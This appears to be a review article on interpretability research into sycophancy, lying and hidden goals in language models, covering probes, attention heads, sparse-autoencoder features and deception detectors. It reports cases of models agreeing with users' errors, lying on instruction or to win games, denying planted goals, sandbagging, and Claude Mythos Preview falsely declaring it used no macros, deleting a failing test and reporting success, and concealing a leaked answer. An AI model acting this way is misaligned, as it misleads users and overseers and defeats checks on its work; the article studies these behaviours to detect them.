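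Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used the same kind of challenge on two newer models. They trained probes to distinguish giving in from holding firm, then steered the models away from giving in. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer:

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 52% |
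| Instruction to stay truthful | 41% | 38% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45% | 43% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34% | 25% |
| Probe directions in MLPs | 44% | 44% |
| Probe directions in the residual stream | 41% | 44% |

Probes on Gemma's residual stream were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, but steering the residual stream had no useful effect. The example of a sycophantic reply opens with an apology, while the non-sycophantic example doesn't, so these probes may partly have detected apologies. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes the probe direction's steering performance as limited, which seems fair for Gemma but harsh for Llama. The attention heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology, which fits the idea that the apology helps cause the model to change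 its answer.

Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along a truthfulness direction from earlier research. Its first and second answers both became more accurate, but it gave in to pressure about as often as before. The truthfulness and sycophancy directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 across attention heads. The researchers concluded that accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on partly different mechanisms.

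### Does the model register the error?

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that sycophancy and lying share a circuit. Pandey tested twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on two main tasks. In the first, the user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks whether it's correct. In the second, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls the second task "factual lying", although it doesn't require the model to lie.

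For each task, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between the right and wrong versions. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the two tasks shared 40 to 87 per cent of their top heads. When Pandey instructed seven models to assert a falsehood, 25 to 74 per cent of the top heads matched those for sycophancy. In Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4, the connections between heads also had nearly the same effects in all three tasks, with correlations above 0.97.

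Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with wrong answers from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed (69 to 70 per cent). Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. But the result also weakens the case for a shared circuit, because the model judged statements just as well without the heads that supposedly detect false ones. Other heads may have compensated on that task. In Qwen3 8B, silencing the shared heads instead lowered agreement by 61 percentage points, and true-or-false accuracy stayed at 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

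Qwen3 8B provides some of the best evidence that a model can represent an error while agreeing with it. In one test it agreed with every wrong answer, yet a probe trained to separate its activations on wrong and right answers also distinguished false statements from true ones with an AUC of 0.85. Its activations therefore contained information about the error, whether or not the model used it. In Gemma 2 27B, ablating the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones raised agreement from 10.5 to 100 per cent, so in that model the information did help prevent agreement with errors.

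Pandey's evidence that models work out the right verdict and then override it is weaker. In Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, the difference between cases where the model resisted and cases where it agreed peaked before the final layer and then shrank. The same pattern could appear if the model had leaned towards agreement all along in the cases where it agreed. In Llama 3.1 70B, the difference did not peak before the final layer.

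Training against sycophancy seems to leave the error signal in place. The training cut agreement with wrong answers from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral 7B and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma 2 2B, but hardly changed how well the probes transferred between tasks. This is unsurprising, since a model has to recognise mistakes to correct them.

### How an opinion redirects the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a user's opinion starts to affect a model's answer. They gave four-option science questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user named a wrong option.

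Any change of answer involves heads that produce the new letter, whatever the reason for the change. As a control, the researchers therefore removed the opinion and swapped the letters of two options, so that the model had to change its letter to stay correct. They then copied activations at the last token from the original run into each changed run, one layer at a time, and calculated

recovery = (d(patched) − d(changed)) / (d(original) − d(changed))

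Here d is the score of the original letter minus the score of the new one. If d is 4 in the original run, −2 in the run with the opinion, and 1 after patching, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

In the control, patching had almost no effect before the layers in which the model retrieves its answer. When the prompt included the user's opinion, patching began to have an effect several layers earlier. Information about the opinion had therefore already reached the last token when the model began to retrieve an answer.

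A few early attention heads carried most of this signal. In Llama, restoring the original outputs of four of them cut agreement from 100 to 13.5 per cent. Restoring ten heads cut it to 19 per cent in Mistral and 23 per cent in Gemma. Probes could read the user's preferred answer, but not the correct one, from Llama's opinion heads. Copying an opinion head's output into an unrelated question did little to promote the first question's wrong answer. The researchers concluded that the heads carry a reference to whichever answer the user prefers, and that later heads use this reference to retrieve the answer.

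The user's opinion directed the model to the wrong option from the start, so "override" is a misleading word for this process. When the researchers translated the activations at each layer into answer probabilities, the correct option was never ahead before the user's option took the lead. Patching showed that the model could still retrieve the correct answer.

When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of Llama's ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Several of the other six encoded the original, correct answer while the model was abandoning it. The researchers infer that these heads suppress that answer, but their probes show only that it was still represented. How the user objects may therefore affect whether the model retrieves the correct answer and rejects it or never retrieves it.

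The head studies disagree partly because they compared different things:

| Study | What differed between the activations | What the heads may represent |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | The user doubts or accepts the answer | A challenge |
| Genadi and colleagues | The model gives in or holds firm | Giving in, or apologising |
| Pandey | The user is wrong or right | An error |
| Chen, Ying and colleagues | The user states a wrong opinion or none | The user's preferred answer |

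A direction that represents the user being wrong should resemble a truth direction more than a direction that represents the model giving in does. Pandey attributes the limited overlap that Genadi and colleagues found to differences in prompt format, but the comparisons would differ even if the prompts were identical. Chen, Ying and colleagues similarly argue that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion.

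### Agreement and praise

Agreement and flattery may need separate remedies, even if both count as sycophancy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished three behaviours in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Agreeing with a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5 is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with one who claims that it equals 6 is genuine agreement. Telling the user "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise in either case. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and computed a difference of means for each behaviour.

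In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine 0.99). By the later layers they were nearly perpendicular (0.07), before moving somewhat closer again. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

In both kinds of agreement, the model repeats the user's answer. If it kept no information about the correct answer, its activations should look the same in both cases. But Qwen almost never agreed with false claims in this dataset unless the researchers steered it, so they must have supplied most of the examples of sycophantic agreement. The directions could therefore show that the model recognises a false sum when it reads one, rather than what happens when it agrees with the user's mistake.

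The main steering test has a similar weakness. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made Qwen accept false claims without changing how often it accepted true ones. But it already accepted all the true ones, so a general push towards agreement would have had the same effect. The researchers report that the separation also holds on harder benchmarks and after they remove the overlap between directions, which is better evidence. The result for praise is also clearer, because steering towards praise could easily have made Qwen accept more false claims but hardly did. A single persona vector for sycophancy could therefore mix flattery with agreement, and training a model to correct users' mistakes may not stop it from flattering them.

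### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Sometimes the model has no answer of its own when it agrees with the user. Lindsey and colleagues, who had found Claude 3.5 Haiku inventing a calculator result for a cosine, also asked it to multiply such a cosine by 5 and round down. In the prompt, the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer.

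In the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from the user's suggested answer, 4, and the 5 that Haiku was about to multiply by, since 4 / 5 = 0.8, and not from the cosine. Haiku had engaged in motivated reasoning, working backwards to find a value that would give the suggested answer and then presenting it as a step in a calculation.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the cosine with a square root that Haiku could calculate, and varied the user's suggested answer in both problems. In the cosine problem, Haiku's working consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, it always calculated the root correctly and reached the right answer, although it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way. In these tests, Haiku followed the user's suggestion only when it couldn't do the calculation.

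Like other attribution graphs, this one can't show why Haiku attended to the suggestion. Features for sycophancy or for using hints might be involved, but the researchers couldn't test this. They also chose a somewhat artificial problem and had a good idea of what they would find.

### When changing an answer is right

When a user has done a calculation that the model can't do, the user's answer is useful evidence. Haiku's mistake was writing as if it had checked the result. It could reasonably have accepted the answer provisionally and noted that it couldn't verify it.

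How far a model should shift towards a user's answer depends on its own confidence and the user's reliability. Suppose it gives answer A a 10 per cent probability and answer B 90 per cent, and users are four times as likely to say A when A is true as when B is true. If a user says A, the odds on A rise from 1/9 to 4/9, which is a probability of 31 per cent, so the model should still answer B. If it had started at 40 per cent for A, the probability would rise to 73 per cent, and it should switch to A. A model can therefore sometimes adopt a user's mistake without being sycophantic.

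Vennemeyer and colleagues require the model to answer correctly under a neutral prompt. This doesn't fully separate cases where the model knows the user is wrong from cases where it is unsure, because it can choose the right option without much confidence. The questions on which a user's opinion changes its answer may be the ones it was least sure about. "Are you sure?" is also some evidence of a mistake if users ask it more often after wrong answers. When Genadi and colleagues challenged Gemma's answers, it changed from right to wrong on 21 per cent of all questions and from wrong to right on 11 per cent.

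Steering the heads reduced sycophancy, apparently not just by making the models less likely to change any answer. The reported accuracy figures imply that Gemma corrected its own mistakes on about 18 per cent of questions with steering, up from 12 per cent without it. In Llama, the figure fell only slightly, from about 12 to 11 per cent.

The opinion heads haven't had a comparable test. Chen, Ying and colleagues used only wrong opinions, so their results don't show whether ablating these heads would also stop a model from accepting a user's valid correction. They found that most of the heads already affected answers in the base version of Llama, and that later training roughly doubled the effect of the strongest ones. Using an answer stated earlier in a text is useful to a base model, since such answers are often right.

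## Are there features for deception, and what do they detect?

A model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia may be mistaken, role-playing or lying. It is mistaken if it represents Sydney as the capital, and role-playing if it is writing dialogue for a character who is bad at geography. It is lying if it represents the claim as false and asserts it to the user anyway. The lie is strategic deception if it serves a goal, such as winning a game or closing a sale. A detector for one of these may not work for the others, and researchers don't always test the one they name. For instance, Pandey argues that sycophancy and lying share a circuit, but part of the evidence comes from a task in which the model only judged whether statements were true.

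Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that a model makes but believes to be false, regardless of its intent. They accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes. The fact may appear clearly in the conversation, for example in the result of a tool the model has just used. The model may reliably give the true answer once researchers remove whatever pushed it to lie. Finally, the model may have been trained in a way that could have succeeded only if it learned the fact. This evidence makes the idea testable but doesn't show why the model made the statement. Knowing falsehoods therefore include both lies a model tells because it was instructed to and lies it tells to protect a plan of its own.

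### Features for betrayal

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model. Some features responded to secrecy, manipulation, people biding their time, and "treacherous turns", in which someone betrays others once it is safe to do so. The text that activated these features most strongly included film dialogue about waiting for revenge and a complaint about a bait-and-switch in a company takeover. A model needs such concepts to predict novels and news, so finding them doesn't show that the model deceives anyone. The researchers warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

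The features can still produce deception. When Templeton and colleagues raised the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed activity, Claude planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user. But that level of activity is far outside the feature's normal range.

The researchers also studied a falsehood that Claude produced without steering. A user asked it to forget a word, which a transformer can't do, and Claude claimed to have done so. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. When they raised that feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also led to an accurate answer.

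The researchers didn't test whether Claude represented its claim as false, so we can't conclude that it knew it was lying. People often say they'll forget something when they mean they won't mention it, and Claude may have learned to do the same. The dilemma feature could simply have responded to an awkward request.

### Lying and keeping secrets on instruction

Lies that a model tells on instruction are easier to study, because researchers can compare them with its honest answers to the same questions. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, did this mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, and distinguished lying from hallucination like this:

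P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | intent to lie)

One experiment used questions that the model got wrong less than 10 per cent of the time when asked plainly and more than 90 per cent of the time when told to lie, so it clearly had the right answers.

When researchers told a language model to lie about Australia's capital, it seemed to prepare the lie before writing it. They translated its activations from partway through the network into words and found "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the marker tokens between the question and the reply. Blocking attention from those markers to the country's name, or to the instruction to lie, disrupted the lie. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads to zero reduced lying to about the level of ordinary mistakes.

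Huan and colleagues call these parts lying circuits, but they may carry instructions in general. A good control would be to ask for a city that is not the capital of Australia. The model might arrive at "Sydney" by the same route without lying. Their comparison of lies and hallucinations has a similar problem. Lies produced activations further from those for true answers than hallucinations did, but only the lies came with an instruction to lie, which could explain the difference by itself.

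Their sales experiment comes closer to strategic deception, although the model's goal still came from the prompt. The model had to sell a product with known flaws over three rounds of conversation, so it had a reason to mislead the buyer but no explicit instruction to do so. Steering it towards honesty usually reduced its sales somewhat, but balanced honesty and sales better than rewording the description of the salesperson's personality did.

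Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, use the word "deception" more loosely. They gave Qwen3 4B a random string of characters, told it the string had to stay hidden, and had a user ask for it. They counted any reply that didn't reveal the string as deceptive, so "I can't share that" would count even though it contains nothing false.

Lim and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace features from words such as "hidden", and kept 112 that changed a reply when steered. To steer a feature, they added or subtracted five times its activity, so a feature at 2 went to 12 or −8. Subtracting from the ten most common features made the model reveal the secret string in every case where it had withheld it. Adding to them made the model withhold the string in 21 per cent of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal it in half of the cases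 where it had withheld it. Strengthening features that supposedly protect a secret shouldn't expose it, so part of the effect probably comes from disrupting the model.

Two features, for confidentiality and for obscuring information, had the most connections to the others. Subtracting from these two alone exposed every secret, compared with an average of 46 per cent for other pairs from the top ten. They may well help the model keep a secret when told to, but that ability is useful in an assistant with access to someone's password.

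### Lying to win a game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave models a reason to lie without telling them to. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden teams, and wrote a record of the earlier rounds. The model secretly leads one team, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. It will probably lose if it admits the truth. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played as few as two games.

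The prompt stated the model's role, so there is good evidence that the model had access to the truth. Its intent is less clear, because players of such games are supposed to hide their roles and the model may have been playing a part. The invented rules did include a law against lying, but a player who broke it could expect a pardon.

In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. The researchers then steered Llama 3.3 70B by turning up or down more than 100 features whose labels suggested deception. In a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, the leader of the slugs still claimed to be a snail either way. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool could control topics.

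These failures make sense if the labels describe what a feature responds to in text. There is no obvious reason for a feature for articles about misinformation to be active when a model writes "I am a Snail". But the experiments don't rule out that something inside the model tracked the lie. It could have been features with unrelated labels, many features together, or something the SAEs left out. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

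They had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and SAE activations separated the cases in which it traded from those in which it refused. But the features that differed most responded to quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, all of which could easily reflect the details of an order. Making an illegal trade also isn't the same as lying about it, so this result is better evidence about compliance than about deception.

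### Training a probe on examples of lies

Probes don't depend on feature labels, but they do depend on their training examples. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on honest and deceptive replies, including replies in role-play. Their tests included a simulated trader with inside information. According to a summary by Huan and colleagues, the AUCs were between 0.96 and 0.999, and the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Huan and colleagues also note that this isn't good enough for a robust defence, and that the probes may have learned to recognise text about deception.

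Probes trained on the same role-play data did worse in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), which used Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC was 0.87 on one set of insider-trading replies, 0.71 on another and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Training the probe on only some directions in activation space raised the last two figures to 0.88 and 0.66, and a search for the best directions raised them to 0.93 and 0.83. The activations therefore contained information that a probe trained on role-play didn't learn to use. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), probes detected one sandbagging model, missed another and raised false alarms over unrelated behaviour.

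Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *Liars' Bench*, to test whether detectors work across different kinds of lies. To check what a model knows, they compare a reply with what it says elsewhere. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four sets from this benchmark. Their training data included 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. The table gives AUCs for Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion weights. The last column is for a probe that they trained and tested on the same kind of lie:

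| What the model lies about | General probe, shallower layer | General probe, deeper layer | Specialised probe, deeper layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

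An AUC of 0.13 means that, given an honest reply and a lie, the probe gave the honest reply the higher deception score 87 per cent of the time, which is much worse than guessing. The original benchmark had reported an AUC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a plain fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of hazardous knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe partly tracks caution. In this set, the lies are denials that resemble refusals, while the honest replies admit to dangerous knowledge, so such a probe would rank the lies as more honest even if the model had no reversed representation of lying. Reversing the probe's scores would raise the AUC to 0.87, but researchers would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect.

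The specialised probes suggest that the model's activations contain information about the lies. But the probes could be using any difference between the lies and the honest replies in a set, and they read activations on a follow-up question instead of on the reply itself. Neither more complex probes nor SAE features consistently improved the results. In Gemma 2 27B, the simplest probe had AUCs of 0.35 to 0.67 on the four sets using ordinary activations, and 0.31 to 0.67 using SAE features. Training on all three types of lie together wasn't the best choice for any set. Moustafa and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. They also didn't report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so their results can't be compared directly with the 95 to 99 per cent.

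### A model with a planted goal

A hidden goal could produce many different lies, so it might be more useful to look for the goal than for any one lie. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, which score answers during RLHF. The model's training text described a fictional study of reward models' biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It also began to act on other biases from the study, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as separate habits. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to look for this goal inside the model.

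Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder on this model using pretraining text, including the descriptions of the study, but no chats. In that text, one feature was active almost only in passages about the study or its biases. When they formatted 100 short questions and statements as messages to an assistant, the feature was active on all 100. Without the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poetry. The model had apparently linked the concept to its role as the assistant.

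Inhibiting this and related features changed what the model wrote. The model had a bias towards ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself, which training had never directly rewarded. Inhibition cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 to about 12 per cent. After listing law schools, the model told the user to call the emergency services in 42 per cent of samples and to vote in 56 per cent. Inhibition reduced these rates to 6 per cent and zero.

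The chocolate bias worked somewhat differently. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", mainly because ordinary cooking features promoted the word directly. Steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". Training seems to have given the model both a general aim and, for a bias it had practised, a habit that depended less on that aim.

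These experiments by Lindsey and colleagues explain how the goal affected the model's answers, but not how the model kept the goal secret when someone asked about it.

A planted goal is also easier to find and inhibit than one that develops by itself. The researchers knew the goal and which behaviours to look for. The fictional study gave the goal a distinctive vocabulary that also appeared in the transcoder's training text, so the transcoder was likely to learn a feature for the goal. If a goal emerged gradually in ordinary training, there might be no text that described it. The model might represent it with common features, such as ones for approval or success, which are also active in many harmless contexts, and researchers wouldn't know which of them to inhibit.

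### When the same denial can be true or false

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes can tell if a model is being honest when it denies having a hidden goal. They used eight models that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have.

They trained the probes on 152,980 conversations from a dataset in which half contained a knowing falsehood. Most conversations ended with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", so the conversation itself showed whether the final answer was a lie. Their largest probe was a small transformer that read several layers and every token of the last exchange. To test a reply, they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, prefilled each possible answer in turn, and subtracted the probe's scores:

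contrast = s("Yes") − s("No")

Subtracting one score from the other reduces the problem of probes responding to text that is merely about deception. For example, an honest reply about fraud might score 0.7 with "Yes" and 0.6 with "No", a difference of 0.1, while a lie might score 0.8 and 0.2, a difference of 0.6.

The probe's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two more. It was 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model doing so. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example. They have some evidence for this from another interpretability tool, but the argument is risky because the probe can never be wrong if every missed lie can count as an honest mistake.

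Another of the models recommended a fictional company, Bird Labs, to customers on an enterprise plan but behaved normally with customers on a free plan. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's false denials of this hidden goal on the enterprise plan, at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, but only 2 per cent of the same denials on the free plan. An auditor who tested only the free plan would therefore miss the goal. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona on the free plan, one that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal.

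The probe may not have been necessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied, and this method had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor had recognised from the model's chain of thought and the honest denials that the monitor hadn't flagged. They removed the chain of thought before testing the probes, but the selection could still have left out the least clear cases.

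The probes also worked on lies about facts. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that led it to switch answers. The consistency of the original answers is strong evidence that the model believed them, and nobody had told it to lie. In Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion weights, both the largest probe and the model's own probabilities distinguished the switched answers almost perfectly.

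### How many alarms would be correct?

As with jailbreaks, most alarms can be false when lies are rare, even if the detector does very well in tests. Suppose that it catches 95 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest replies, and that one reply in 10,000 is a lie. A million replies then contain 100 lies and 999,900 honest replies:

correct alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

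Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about one in 106. For half to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about one honest reply in 10,500. If one reply in ten were a lie, as might happen in a test designed to provoke lying, 91 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

Checking the flagged replies with a second detector of the same quality would leave about 90 lies and 100 false alarms. This assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes, but two probes that both respond to talk of deception would not. Asking more specific questions can also help, though a developer may not know what to ask about. When Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored agents on long tasks, they had to ask about a hidden side task to avoid too many false alarms.

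An auditor of a single model can combine many replies. Across 100 conversations in which the model denies a hidden goal, this detector should flag about 95 of the denials if they are lies and about one if they are honest. But repetition only helps if the detector can pick up the lie. On the free plan, the probe flagged denials of the Bird Labs goal no more often than honest replies, so asking again wouldn't have revealed the goal.

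## What have developers found by looking inside their newest models?

Developers can run probes and sparse autoencoders on their newest models, even during training. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It published the results in April 2026 in the model's *System Card*, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. In controlled tests of deception detectors, researchers know which replies are lies. Anthropic's researchers didn't have this information for Mythos Preview, because nobody had told the model to deceive or planted a goal in it.

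### Choosing which transcripts to read

The researchers began with a list of concepts, including deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They found SAE features for each concept, then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded each feature's peak activity. They flagged a transcript if a feature's peak was in the top 1 per cent relative to a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers discarded groups in which Mythos Preview was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. They read the most worrying of the rest.

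The number of flags says very little about how often the model misbehaves, because even a feature that tracks nothing bad has a top 1 per cent. With 50 independent features and sampled transcripts that resemble the reference set, the share with at least one flag would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5 per cent

The pipeline is better seen as a way to choose which transcripts to read. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored. In another, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a tool to do so, and it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this workaround. The solution was valid, so checking only the result would have missed the problem. Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes could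 teach the model to ignore restrictions even when it represents doing so as wrong.

### The variable that declared compliance

SAE features have short labels, which can leave a lot unexplained. Anthropic therefore also used an *activation verbalizer*, a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in words. The researchers trained the verbalizer from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. It can invent details, so they mainly trusted concepts that recurred across several tokens.

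In one task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set an unused variable, No_macro_used, to True. At that line, the verbalizer produced phrases such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". At other tokens it produced guesses about what a grader would check, although nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader.

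This is suggestive, but a false declaration that does nothing looks like an attempt to fool a checker, so the verbalizer could have inferred that motive from an activation that represented only the line of code. The researchers could check this by showing Mythos Preview the same script as someone else's work. If the verbalizer gave the same descriptions, they would be about the code rather than the model's motive. The researchers also didn't test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected what the model wrote.

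In a second case, the model had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10 per cent of tokens. SAE features for rule-breaking were also active, but the researchers found no SAE feature for graders. They trust the verbalizer and suspect that the SAE was too small to learn one. They may be right, but their explanation would be more convincing if they had predicted beforehand that the feature would be missing. The prompt had also mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so the model had an obvious reason to represent grading.

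### Hiding a leaked answer

In the clearest cover-up, the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak, and widened its confidence interval to make the estimate look "tight but not implausibly tight".

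| What the model did | Features of concern that were active |
|---|---|
| Wrote the broad search | None |
| Saw the answer | Cheating, having privileged information |
| Wrote that the leak was unintentional | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" |
| Widened the interval | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

The features in the last row add little, because the model had already written down why it widened the interval. The first row is more informative, since it suggests that the search really was an accident. But inactive features are weak evidence, because in the Secret Hitler experiments, features labelled as deception were inactive during most of the lies.

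Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They all came from earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and the company found none in the final version. Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in settings that offer more opportunity for cover-ups. A cover-up that left no sign in the transcript would probably not have counted as a clear case.

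### Features that can restrain the model

A feature for wrongdoing can be active without causing the wrongdoing. In one transcript, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to finish a job and began searching a running program's memory for them, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When the researchers turned the feature down, the model stuck to ordinary methods. When they turned it up, the model also searched less, because it more often stopped and refused.

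Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and the fact that it is bad. A small increase in the feature's activity can introduce the act as an option, while a large increase triggers refusal. In some other transcripts, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour before stronger steering reduced it. Researchers found something similar in some jailbreaks, where the model represents a request as harmful but not strongly enough to trigger refusal.

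Some causes of destructive actions had little to do with rules. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made these actions more common, apparently because it deliberated less before acting. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer.

### Suppressing awareness of a test

A safety test is much less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. To estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised tests, the researchers applied the verbalizer at the marker that opens each of the model's turns. They used automated audits, in which a simulated user puts the model in difficult situations, and excluded scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. They found awareness of being tested in 7.6 per cent of turns, usually unspoken, and ambiguous signs of it in another 9.4 per cent. Since a conversation has several turns, about 29 per cent of conversations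 contained some unspoken awareness. In ordinary use of Claude Code inside the company, they found awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns.

The low figure for ordinary use suggests that the verbalizer doesn't flag evaluation awareness indiscriminately. But fixing code is very different from an audit in which a user tries to buy enriched uranium, and Anthropic says that false signs of awareness could be more common in high-stakes use. Results from a probe for evaluation awareness matched the verbalizer's only weakly, so the 29 per cent figure is a rough estimate.

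The researchers then checked whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better. They computed a steering vector from the difference between prompts where an agent recognises a test and prompts where it doesn't. They made two similar vectors, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed, and ran the audits while steering the model away from each.

Any steering can disturb a model, so they also steered with vectors for irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving. Suppose the average score for misaligned behaviour is 1.5 without steering, 1.6 with an irrelevant vector and 1.9 with awareness suppressed. The best estimate of the effect of suppressing awareness is then 0.3, not 0.4.

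In the real experiment, the model mentioned being tested less often and behaved moderately worse. The largest increase was in helping users misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, this early version of Mythos Preview still behaved better in the audits than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

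These results don't support the worry that the model behaves well mostly because it detects that it is being tested, but they don't rule it out. The researchers kept the steering weak enough to avoid garbled replies, and the model may represent tests in more than one way. The increase in misuse is also ambiguous. Suspicious requests are common in safety tests, so a vector for "this is a test" could include general suspicion of the user. Removing that suspicion would make the model more likely to help with misuse, even if being tested had no effect on its behaviour.

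### Checking descriptions of activations

It is hard to know whether to believe a verbalizer when nobody knows what an activation really represents. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to train verbalizers that partly addresses this. They added a second model, the reconstructor, which reads only the verbalizer's text and tries to rebuild the activation:

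activation → description → rebuilt activation

They trained the two models together so that the rebuilt activation would match the original as closely as possible. The design is like a sparse autoencoder's, except that a passage of English replaces the list of features. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions were poor at first and became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

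The training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activation, so a description with a false detail can still score well if that detail doesn't affect the reconstruction. Researchers could check a claim by deleting it from the description and seeing whether the reconstruction gets worse.

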